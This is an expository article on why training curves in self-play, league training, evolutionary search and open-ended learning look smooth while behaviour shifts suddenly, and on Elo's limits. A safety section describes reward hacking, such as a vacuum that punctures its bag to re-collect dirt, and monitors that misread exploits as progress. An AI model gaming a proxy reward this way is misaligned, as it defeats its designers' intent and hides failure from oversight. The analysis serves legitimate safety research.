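# Smooth training curves and sudden changes of behaviour in self-play and open-ended learning

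## Training curves and sudden changes in behaviour

People who train a machine-learning system usually plot an aggregate metric against the number of training steps to follow its progress. The metric is one number that summarises performance over many games, tasks or examples. When a system learns by playing against itself, by simulated evolution or by an open-ended search for new problems, the metric often rises steadily for a long time. During the same run, new behaviour can appear abruptly, such as adopting a strategy the system had never used, using an object as a tool or exploiting a loophole in the scoring rules. Researchers want to know why smooth curves and abrupt changes occur together, and whether they could predict the changes from the metric or some other signal.

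Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to get more of them. The adjustable part is usually a neural network, and the numbers that training changes are its parameters. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

### How the systems train

Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple example of a training step in AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, plus an estimate of the final result from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A search procedure uses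 both to explore many continuations and returns revised move probabilities, from which the program picks the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the program adjusts the network's parameters slightly, so that its estimates move towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those of the search. The next games use the updated network, so the opponent improves whenever the learner does.

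The copy can also be an older one, because researchers regularly save checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the model at one point in training, and can use any of them as an opponent. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) call it naive self-play when every player runs the latest version, but they also count play against a stored set of past versions as self-play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement outside board games, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side adapts to it, and then the two swap roles.

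Training against past versions matters because an agent that plays only its latest self can forget how to beat older ones. The risk is greatest in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the strategies in such a game cannot be ranked from worst to best. An agent can therefore keep beating its most recent self while cycling through the same strategies.

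League training is self-play against a population of frozen and learning opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues introduced it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and destroy each other's buildings. Their league had twelve learning agents, three of them "main" agents, and a growing stock of checkpoints. A main agent plays 35 per cent of its games against current main agents, 50 per cent against past players from the whole league, and 15 per cent against old main players it can no longer beat or past exploiters. Past players that are harder for the agent to beat are chosen more often. By default, each is weighted by (1 − *x*) raised to a power, where *x* is the agent's win rate against that player. With a power of 2, three opponents that the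 agent beats in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games would be chosen about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of the time.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning update follows. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft II system, explains that once an opponent is chosen, the learner can treat it as part of the environment. The league's other nine agents are exploiters. Three "main exploiters" train against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. When a main exploiter defeats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or reaches its time limit, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league and resets the exploiter to its starting parameters.

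In evolutionary search, a candidate solution's genome is the description that encodes it, a mutation is a random change to the genome, fitness is the candidate's score, and selection decides which candidates leave offspring. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a method called MAP-Elites. Suppose the user wants fast robots of every build. The user divides height and weight into ranges to make a grid, and the method keeps the fastest robot found so far in each cell. At each step, the method picks a robot from the grid at random, mutates its genome, simulates the result, and measures its height, weight and speed. The new robot goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot, which the method discards.

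Open-ended learning is training that keeps generating new tasks, opponents or solutions and has no fixed end point. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual motive, which is that a system trained on a finite set of challenges reaches a "learning wall", where it can learn nothing more from them. In XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, a task consists of a physical layout, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), the agent plays such a task for 900 time steps, earns one point for every step in which its goal holds, and updates its network. The task generator responds to the agent's performance, so the mixture of tasks keeps changing as the agent improves.

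Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) notes that no rigorous one exists, and proposes as a test whether ever better performance requires the agent to keep taking in information at a rate that does not fade to zero. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) instead call a system open-ended if its products are novel and learnable to an observer. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who has studied more of the history predicts them better. Television static fails this test because nothing new remains once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. The successive policies of a self-play Go program pass it, so the four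 kinds of training overlap.

### The usual curves and what they average over

Training curves for games usually plot a rating. Elo ratings are fitted to game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. A rating averages over opponents and over everything that happens within a game. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues computed ratings from evaluation games between different players at one second per move, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents its progress as an Elo curve.

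Loss and reward are the quantities that training itself works on. AlphaZero's loss for one position is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the result of the game and *v* the network's estimate of it, **π** is the search's move probabilities and **p** the network's, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. Each update averages over a batch of 4,096 positions, so an opening that occurs in a handful of them barely touches the figure. The loss also measures error against a moving target, because the positions and the search results change as the player does. A lower loss therefore need not mean a stronger player.

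Average reward is the total points in an episode, averaged over episodes or tasks. It is a poor measure of progress in naive self-play because an agent wins half its games against itself, however good it becomes. It is also hard to interpret across many different tasks, since a good score in one may be a poor score in another. For this reason, Stooke and colleagues call measuring an agent's progress in XLand an open research problem.

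Coverage is a metric for searches that aim at variety. It is the share of predefined behaviour types for which the search has found at least one solution. In MAP-Elites, this is roughly the share of grid cells that hold a robot. Coverage averages over cells and ignores how well the robots in them perform.

### Qualitative shifts, and three claims about them

A qualitative shift is the appearance of a kind of behaviour that was absent or very rare before, such as a new strategy, the use of a tool, or an exploit. A new kind of behaviour may stay rare for a long time. For example, Vinyals and colleagues consider a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight only with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and handles them badly, it wins less often, so reinforcement learning pushes it back to using only ground units. If a later checkpoint nevertheless builds and uses aircraft in a third of its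 games, a qualitative shift has taken place.

Researchers need a list of strategies and a frequency threshold to identify a shift in behaviour. The onset is the training step at which a strategy's frequency first passes the threshold, so a different threshold gives a different onset. Researchers using a more detailed list will also find more shifts in the same run. The shifts can still be real, but a report of a sudden change is hard to assess unless it includes the list and the threshold.

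Discussions of sudden change tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence. One is that the behaviour changed quickly. Researchers test this by counting the behaviour at many checkpoints, but the time between checkpoints limits how precisely they can time the change. With one checkpoint a day, a change that took ten minutes can look the same as one that took twenty hours.

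Another is that the change was visible in the curve, meaning that the aggregate metric jumped or bent at about the time the change began. A quick change may not be visible in this way. For example, both players in naive self-play acquire a new opening at the same update, so the training win rate stays at one half. The curve can still show a slow change if the behaviour gradually comes to decide most games.

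The last claim is that somebody could have predicted the change, which depends entirely on information available before it began. A rating might jump on the day a strategy first appears, with nothing unusual in the curve the day before. That change was visible in the curve but could not have been predicted from it. Conversely, a designer who reads the scoring rules closely may spot a loophole before training starts, and the agent may later use it without any visible effect on the curve.

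### Whether, when, which and how much

The question "Could somebody have predicted the shift?" is still too broad, because a forecast can be right about one aspect of a shift and useless about another. It can be divided into four narrower questions.

*Whether* a shift will come at all is often the easiest question to answer. A league contains exploiters meant to find new ways of beating the main agents, and it would be odd if they found none. Predicting *when* it will come means giving an onset, or at least a range of training steps. Predicting *which* behaviour will appear means naming or describing it beforehand, which is difficult if it fits no known category. *How much* it will matter depends on its effect on an outcome people care about. An exploiter's strategy may beat the current main agents and still be easy for other players to defeat, as Vinyals and colleagues warn, so a striking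 new behaviour can turn out to be minor.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. It starts from the definition of open-endedness by novelty and learnability, and assumes that a higher loss for the observer goes with a lower predicted probability. It follows that, whatever an observer knows at a given time, the system will later produce something to which that observer assigned an even lower probability.

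The derivation is sound, but it proves less than the conclusion suggests. It holds for systems that meet the definition, and Hughes and colleagues allow that a real system may meet it only up to some time horizon. It also concerns an observer who stopped watching, while under the other half of the definition an observer who keeps watching predicts better. Because the result is about how surprising the products are, it leaves open whether someone could forecast the timing or size of a change without knowing its content.

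Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) are less definite in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They grant that the products of an open-ended search may lie so far from its starting conditions that predicting qualitative effects looks intractable, but they think higher-level regularities may exist. To look for them, they propose running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into copies that differ only in their random numbers, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If all the copies find a similar behaviour at very different times, one can predict the behaviour but not when it will appear.

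### Why this bears on safety

Designers can rarely reward exactly the outcome they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. An exploit, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the intended outcome. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. On the reward curve this would look like excellent cleaning, so a monitor that tracks only the curve may miss a new exploit or record it as progress.

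Sheth and colleagues argue that developers must keep checking the safety of an open-ended system, because its later products may fail a risk threshold that its current ones pass. Their formula establishes only that this can happen. How often it happens, and with how much warning, are empirical questions. Forecasting when behaviour will change would help developers set the interval between safety tests, forecasting which behaviour will change would help them choose the tests, and forecasting how much it will change would help them decide whether to stop a run.

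### The kinds of evidence

Mathematics comes first. It can show that a smooth total is compatible with sudden jumps and how one process can produce both, but not which process is at work in a given system. The design of the measures comes next, starting with Elo ratings and then moving to coverage and related measures, because the way a measure is calculated shows what it must leave out in any run.

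Records of long runs come next. They cover game-playing agents, bacteria that biologists have kept evolving in the laboratory, and digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs. These records give real sequences of events, but often from few runs, and people worked out the explanations afterwards. Case reports of exploits and of program search guided by language models prove that particular surprises happened, but they are weak evidence of how often surprises happen, because people rarely write up the uneventful runs.

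Next, researchers compare language models of different sizes to see whether abilities appear suddenly with scale, which differs from change during one training run. Last are controlled experiments in which researchers follow many separate skills from checkpoint to checkpoint, look for measurable warning signs before a change, or try to forecast when an exploit will take over. These experiments bear most directly on prediction, but mostly in systems small enough, or with behaviours familiar enough, that the experimenters knew beforehand what to look for.

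## How smooth totals and sudden jumps can come from the same process

The same process can often explain both a steady curve and an abrupt change of behaviour. Averaging, pass marks, gaps between measurements and plotting only the best result so far can each make gradual progress look sudden, or the reverse. The arithmetic is simple, and almost none of it depends on how neural networks work.

### Many small steps add up to a slope

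Suppose a score is the average of 200 equally weighted skills, each either absent (0) or present (100). When the system acquires a skill, that skill's score jumps from 0 to 100, but the average rises by only half a point. If a researcher estimates the average from 1,000 pass-or-fail trials, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 1.6 points when the true score is near 50, so a half-point rise is too small to distinguish from noise. If the system acquires one skill every thousand steps, the 200 abrupt changes produce an almost straight line in the average.

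Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out a version with unequal weights, which also accounts for the shape of the curve. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls as a power law when the model is enlarged or trained on more data, meaning that every tenfold increase multiplies the loss (measured from its final floor) by the same factor. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. They also assume that the network learns the most frequently useful units first, and that how often a unit is useful falls as a power law down that order.

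The derivation is short. Rank the skills by how often they help, and let the fraction of examples that call for the *k*th skill be

*p*ₖ = *C* / *k*¹⁺ᵅ

where α is a positive number and *C* makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose each example calls for exactly one skill, and its loss is *b* before the network learns that skill and *a* afterwards. Once the network has the first *n* skills, its average loss is *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the fraction of examples whose skill is still missing. That fraction is the sum of *p*ₖ over all *k* greater than *n*. The area under the curve *C*/*k*¹⁺ᵅ from *n* to infinity approximates it, and that area is (*C*/α) × *n*⁻ᵅ. The loss above the floor is therefore proportional to *n*⁻ᵅ, which is a power law.

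With α = 0.4, the first skill covers 32 per cent of examples, the second 12 per cent and the hundredth 0.05 per cent. The missing fraction is about 31 per cent after ten skills, 13 per cent after a hundred and 5 per cent after a thousand. Dividing *p*ₙ by the fraction still missing gives roughly α/*n*, so the loss removed by the hundredth skill is only about 0.4 per cent of the loss that remains after it. The first few steps would be visible on a plot but the later ones would not, although each is just as abrupt for the examples it affects.

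Converting the number of skills learned into training steps requires a further assumption about how fast each skill is learned. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training steps is α/(α + 1), or 0.29 here, and ten times as much training roughly halves the excess loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also calculates the exponent for skills that arrive one after another at a steady rate. It is then α, and ten times as much training cuts the excess loss to 40 per cent of its previous value. Inferring how common the skills are from the slope of a loss curve therefore requires knowing how the network schedules them.

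Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to report whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this contrast on 64 similar tasks and found that the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in loss on the median task. The more frequent tasks were mostly learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. None of those tasks built on another. Minniti and colleagues argue that when skills do build on one another, the order of learning depends on prerequisites as well as frequency, and a network can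 learn a rare skill early if it already has the skill that the rare one builds on. In a further test, loss on tasks that combined two skills could fall in two stages, with a plateau while the network still lacked the second skill.

The case is weaker for language models. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) across models of different sizes, and on most tokens it fell at several sizes instead of dropping once. That fits the theory if most tokens draw on many skills, but it also fits a theory with no discrete skills, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler account. The power law is consistent with both theories, because the average loss would also follow it if every skill improved gradually along the same power law.

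They think the model could help with forecasting. Anyone who could estimate how often a skill would help in the training data could estimate when a network would learn it. The frequency estimate would come from the data, since the loss curve alone gives at most a count of the skills learned so far, and only if the model is right.

### A pass mark turns a slope into a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole answer succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. The table gives the probability of success for tasks of three lengths.

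| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

*p* changes smoothly, but an observer who sees only the 20-step column would report that the system could barely do the task and then suddenly could. Near *p* = 0.8, raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the success rate, while near 0.99 it adds about 16. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that with error rate ε per step, the chance of getting *N* steps right is at most *e* raised to the power −ε*N*. So success stays low until the error rate falls to around one in *N*, and it jumps later on longer tasks.

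Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combined this formula with a per-token loss that falls smoothly as models grow, and obtained sharp rises like those in published plots. Researchers still dispute how many of the published jumps arise this way. Schaeffer et al. also point out that a small test set makes the rise look sharper. At *p* = 0.7, a 20-step answer succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so a model will score zero on a 100-question test about 92 times in 100, and a small but growing ability will usually look like no ability.

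Such a jump is still a real change in behaviour. If an exploit in a game takes 20 exact moves and earns nothing otherwise, the designers will care whether an agent completes it 1 per cent or 82 per cent of the time. But the formula makes the jump easier to forecast. A researcher who knows the length of the task and tracks *p* can work out that success will pass one half when *p* reaches 0.966, and can extrapolate *p* to estimate roughly when that will happen. This is the easiest of the sudden changes in this section to predict, provided somebody is measuring *p*.

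The formula's weak point is its assumption that steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say does not hold. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, with human solving time in place of the number of steps, as a null model, the simplest process that would produce the observed pattern. It finds that real models come close to this null model on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. On long tasks, the formula can overestimate success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the per-step accuracy of language-model agents fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long task to 0.44 in the last third, because an agent that has gone wrong rarely recovers.

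A forecast based on *p* alone can also be too low. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test of customer-service tasks on which the language model GPT-4o succeeded 61 per cent of the time on a single attempt and succeeded on all eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2 per cent of the time (0.61 to the power 8). Presumably some tasks were easy enough for the model to pass every time and others were nearly hopeless. Such forecasts need checking against cases like these before anyone relies on them.

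### Gaps between checkpoints and averages over runs

Widely spaced checkpoints make a sudden jump look more gradual than it was. If a skill's score rises from 0 to 100 within 50 training steps and the researchers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the plotted rise is one-twentieth as steep as the real one.

The methods researchers use to find sudden changes have the same problem. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) defines a breakthrough as the step where the rise over the next window of steps most exceeds the rise over the previous one. Where a checkpoint is missing, the method fills in the value from its neighbours, for example estimating the loss at 50,000 steps from the checkpoints at 45,000 and 55,000. If the filled-in value is the midpoint of the two and the window is 5,000 steps, the difference there is always zero, so the method cannot find a break at that step. It will also return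 a "breakthrough" for any curve, including pure noise, because some step always has the largest difference, so a reader needs to know how large the break was as well as when it happened.

How much checkpoint spacing matters depends on the question. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) estimates that sparser checkpoints can shift the timing of a low point in one of a network's internal measures by a few hundred steps. That is harmless if the behaviour follows thousands of steps later, but it makes a forecast useless if the lead time is only a few hundred. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracts the main patterns of change from a training run, and the five leading patterns changed with the spacing. Their overlap with the patterns found at a spacing of 100 steps was 0.85 at 200 steps, 0.74 at 500 and 0.53 at 1,000, where 1 would mean identical. That experiment used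 a tiny problem with 30 training sequences, so the numbers will not carry over to other systems, but the overlap will probably still fall as the spacing grows.

Averaging over runs smooths out jumps in much the same way. Ten runs might differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices. If the first run jumps from 0 to 100 at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on, the mean rises by ten points every thousand steps. At step 5,000 the mean is 50, though every run scores either 0 or 100.

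Psychologists noticed this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites an early warning by W. K. Estes that a mean curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the average learning curve looks continuous, although each mouse improved quickly and at its own time. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves from people practising cognitive tasks. Several power laws joined end to end fitted the individual curves better than the single smooth power law familiar from averages, even after allowing for the extra complexity. Performance dipped briefly at the joins and then usually surpassed its earlier level.

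Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, recommend aligning the animals at the point where each passes a set criterion before averaging their scores. This restores the step in the average, but it can also create a false one when scores are noisy. The first score above the criterion is partly luck, so aligning the animals there lines up their lucky scores and puts a bump in the average. Using half the test items to find the crossing and the other half to draw the curve avoids this.

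*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect across model sizes. They trained small language-model-style networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not. If a share π of runs succeeds with average score *s* and the rest score about zero, the mean is about π*s*, which rises gradually with π, while the most common score jumps when the successful group becomes the larger one. Zhao and colleagues saw both the gradual rise and the jump, and by picking seeds they could make the same set-up look sudden or steady. The two groups remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error measure, so exact-match scoring does not explain them.

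This limits forecasts in a way the other calculations do not. Someone could know the exact odds of success at every size and still be unable to predict whether the next run will have the ability.

### A best-so-far curve is a staircase by construction

Researchers usually plot the best result found so far in an evolutionary or program search. This curve can only stay level or rise, so it looks like a staircase whatever the search is doing, and readers can easily take each jump for a moment of insight.

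The right comparison is a search that learns nothing and draws candidates at random from a fixed distribution. *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows that the *n*th draw is a new record with probability 1/*n*, because each of the first *n* draws is equally likely to be the largest. Counting the first draw, the expected number of records in *n* draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is close to the natural logarithm of *n* plus 0.577. This gives 5.2 records for 100 draws and 7.5 for 1,000. The variance formula in *A record-driven growth process* (2008) gives standard deviations of about 1.9 and 2.4, so three to ten records in 1,000 draws would not be unusual. *Records in the classical and quantum standard map* (2015) shows that these results hold for any distribution, as long as ties do not occur.

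A search that draws candidates at random often has a long plateau that ends in a late breakthrough. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) derives that records arrive at an even rate on a logarithmic time scale, so going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 brings about as many new records (2.3 on average) as going from 100 to 1,000. The best of 1,000 draws is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that nothing improves in the second half of the search is one half. Evolving populations also have long plateaus, but chance is not the only cause.

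The size of the steps, unlike their number, depends on the distribution of scores. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is proportional to 1/*x* for large *x*. Then half of all new records are at least double the old one, and a search with no memory keeps making large jumps for as long as it runs.

Under this null model of independent draws, the chance that one record immediately follows another shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. In a symmetric random walk, where each value builds on the last, that chance stays at one half however long the walk, according to *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017). Improvements that come in clusters late in a search are therefore evidence that new candidates build on old ones.

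In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), a language model rewrote programs over 100 rounds in several planning problems. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. The last improvement came at round 9 in one problem and at round 50 or later in all the others, with the latest at rounds 90 and 99. If each round were an independent draw, the last improvement would fall in the second half about half the time, so a single late improvement doesn't mean much. Late improvements in all but one of the problems mildly suggest that the search builds on its results.

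Running the null model alongside the search is better. If the trials are independent, *Show Your Work* (2019) shows how to compute the expected best-so-far curve from a single round of random search. The paper presents the method for tuning language-processing models, but it isn't specific to them. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) made a similar comparison for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, giving each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting a language model without feedback gained little after the first few proposals, while the evolutionary versions kept improving, which a record count alone could not have shown.

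*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that many short searches from separate seeds often beat fewer long ones with the same total budget. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with one seed ranked best with forty.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

These calculations start from a known process and work out its curve, but different processes can produce the same curve. A smooth rise can come from gradual progress on everything, from hundreds of separate jumps, or from one jump that the researchers averaged over runs or sampled too rarely. A sharp rise may be a real jump in one skill or steady improvement scored only as pass or fail. One training run can contain all of these.

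Scoring each skill separately at every checkpoint is the most direct way to distinguish many staggered jumps from gradual progress. The total is unreliable even for detecting that a change happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a large change appears as a bump in the slope of the loss, but most changes are too small to produce one, so a slope without a bump is not evidence that nothing changed.

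A continuous score, such as the success rate per step or the share of subtasks completed, counts partial success that a pass mark ignores. Khanal and colleagues use the share of subtasks completed, so an agent that finishes eight subtasks out of ten scores higher than one that finishes a single subtask, whereas a pass mark would give both zero. If the continuous score rises smoothly while the pass rate jumps, the pass mark explains the jump, but if both jump together, there is another cause.

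Closely spaced checkpoints show how fast a change was. Saving them throughout a long run takes a lot of storage, but researchers who kept a checkpoint from shortly before the change can restart there and save more often, as long as they also kept the random seed and the order of the data. Plotting a separate curve for each of several seeds shows whether each run changes gradually or only their mean does. Few projects have enough compute to train several seeds of a large model. *PolyPythias* (2025) took 45 additional training runs to reach ten seeds at each of five fairly small sizes of language model. To check a best-so-far curve, researchers need the scores of all the candidates, including the failures. They can shuffle the order of the scores many times and count the records each time to see how many steps the same scores would produce by chance.

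Scoring each skill separately requires someone to list the skills first, a drawback that matters most in open-ended learning. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid the list by grouping training examples whose loss changes at the same time. On three-digit addition, grouping by the plain loss separated the digit positions but missed carrying, because a single example can depend on both. When they split each example's loss by the direction in which the network's parameters were moving, carrying formed its own group. The method uses checkpoints from the whole run, so it can date a breakthrough nobody had thought to test for, but only once the run has ended.

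## What an Elo rating records and what it leaves out

Elo ratings are averages too, and they rest on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10⁻ᵈ), where *d* = (A's rating − B's rating) / 400

Only the gap between two ratings affects the predicted win rate, so researchers can set the zero wherever they like, often at an untrained player's rating. Inverting the formula gives a gap of 400 × log₁₀(*w* / (1 − *w*)) points for a win rate *w*. If a checkpoint beats its predecessor in 70 per cent of games, *w* / (1 − *w*) is 2.33, its logarithm is 0.368, and the gap is about 147 points.

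If ten checkpoints in a row each beat the previous one in 70% of games, the Elo curve climbs 1,472 points. The formula then implies that the newest checkpoint would beat the starting one about 4,800 times for every loss, but researchers can plot the curve without ever playing those two against each other.

### From results to ratings

Elo's own method adjusts the ratings after every game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the change in a player's rating as *K* × (result − predicted chance of winning), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. With *K* at 32 and a gap of 147 points, the stronger player gains 9.6 points for a win and loses 22.4 for a defeat. If it wins 70 games in 100, the gains and losses cancel and the gap stays the same.

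Researchers can also fit all the ratings at once to a table of results. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings stop changing when each player's predicted win rates against the others have the same total as its actual win rates. The fit therefore depends only on each player's actual total, so many different tables give the same ratings.

In rock-paper-scissors, the extreme case, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have the same rating. Elo therefore predicts an even chance in every match, although the two strategies determine the result. A learner that switched from always playing rock to always playing paper would change its behaviour completely, but its rating against an even mixture of the three would stay the same.

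The mix of opponents also affects Elo ratings. Suppose each strategy in rock-paper-scissors wins its good match 99 per cent of the time, and a second copy of scissors is added to the pool. Rock now has two opponents it usually beats, and paper has two it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings put rock about 180 points above paper and predict that rock will win 74 per cent of their games, when it actually wins 1 per cent. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that, without transitivity, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. This is a problem for league training, where the pool of opponents keeps growing and may fill up with near-copies of one strategy.

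### Splitting a table into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues convert each win rate into log-odds, which on the Elo scale is the gap in points between the two players. A player's rating is its average gap over all players, including itself. The differences between ratings make up the transitive part of the table, which the ratings keep, and the remainder is the cyclic part, which they leave out. For example, if checkpoint A beats B in 70 per cent of games, B beats C in 70 per cent, and C beats A in 60 per cent, the ratings are 25.6 for A, 0 for B and −25.6 for C.

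| Match | Actual gap in points | Gap between ratings | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | +147.2 | +25.6 | +121.6 |
| B against C | +147.2 | +25.6 | +121.6 |
| C against A | +70.4 | −51.2 | +121.6 |

Going around the triangle, the remainder is the same for each pair, as it must be with three players, and it is much larger than the part the ratings explain. Elo can reproduce a table perfectly only if the gaps around every such triangle add up to zero, and here they add up to 365.

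Real programs can beat one another in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. The version with a value network won 70 per cent of its games against the version with a policy network, the policy-network version won all its games against Zen, and Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three matches. Adding two numbers per program to describe the cyclic part of the results gave the right favourite in all three.

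Results among three players can also fail to add up without forming a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, each in 70 per cent of games, Elo predicts that A beats C in 84 per cent. If A actually beats C in 70 per cent, the order of the players is still clear, but the rating gaps are wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that many real games are transitive but not additive, so a large remainder does not prove that there is a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

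Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extended the split from tables to whole games. Their simplest purely cyclic game places each player at a point on a disc. The best reply to any opponent on the rim is a quarter-turn away, always in the same direction. A learner that starts on the rim and always moves to the best reply to its latest self therefore returns to its starting point after four updates, having beaten its predecessor each time. A rating based only on matches between successive versions would rise at every step.

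Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people actually play are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everybody, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play. They found this shape in nine real games. They also proved that Go contains a cycle at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies long, by constructing strategies that use their early moves to signal who they are and then play out a prearranged result. Nobody would play such strategies in earnest, so the proof shows that huge cycles exist but not that they will arise in training.

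If the spinning-top picture is right, Elo leaves out the most in the middle of a run and the least near the end of a very successful one. The picture also suggests how large a pool of past opponents, such as AlphaStar's, needs to be. Under its assumptions, training against a pool of fixed size converges if each new agent beats every member of the pool and the pool is at least as large as the lowest layer of skill that any member occupies.

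### Nash averaging

In a 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a replacement for the plain average. It is based on a game in which two managers each pick a mixture of agents from the same list, and one agent is drawn at random from each mixture to play. A mixture that no other mixture beats on average is called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds of winning against that mixture.

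In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is one third of each. If someone adds a second scissors, the two copies share scissors' third and every agent still scores zero, so duplicates no longer distort the result. When one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's score measures how badly it loses to that agent.

A drawback of using the method to follow a training run, as its inventors point out, is that the weights can jump when the results change only slightly. In their example, three agents start in a cycle, and a steadily growing transitive part favours the first. As long as the third agent has the edge over the first, the mixture gives them equal weight. Once the first gains even a tiny edge over the third, its weight goes from one half to one and the third's from one half to zero. A researcher plotting these weights would see a sudden shift produced by the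 measure, much as a pass mark produces one.

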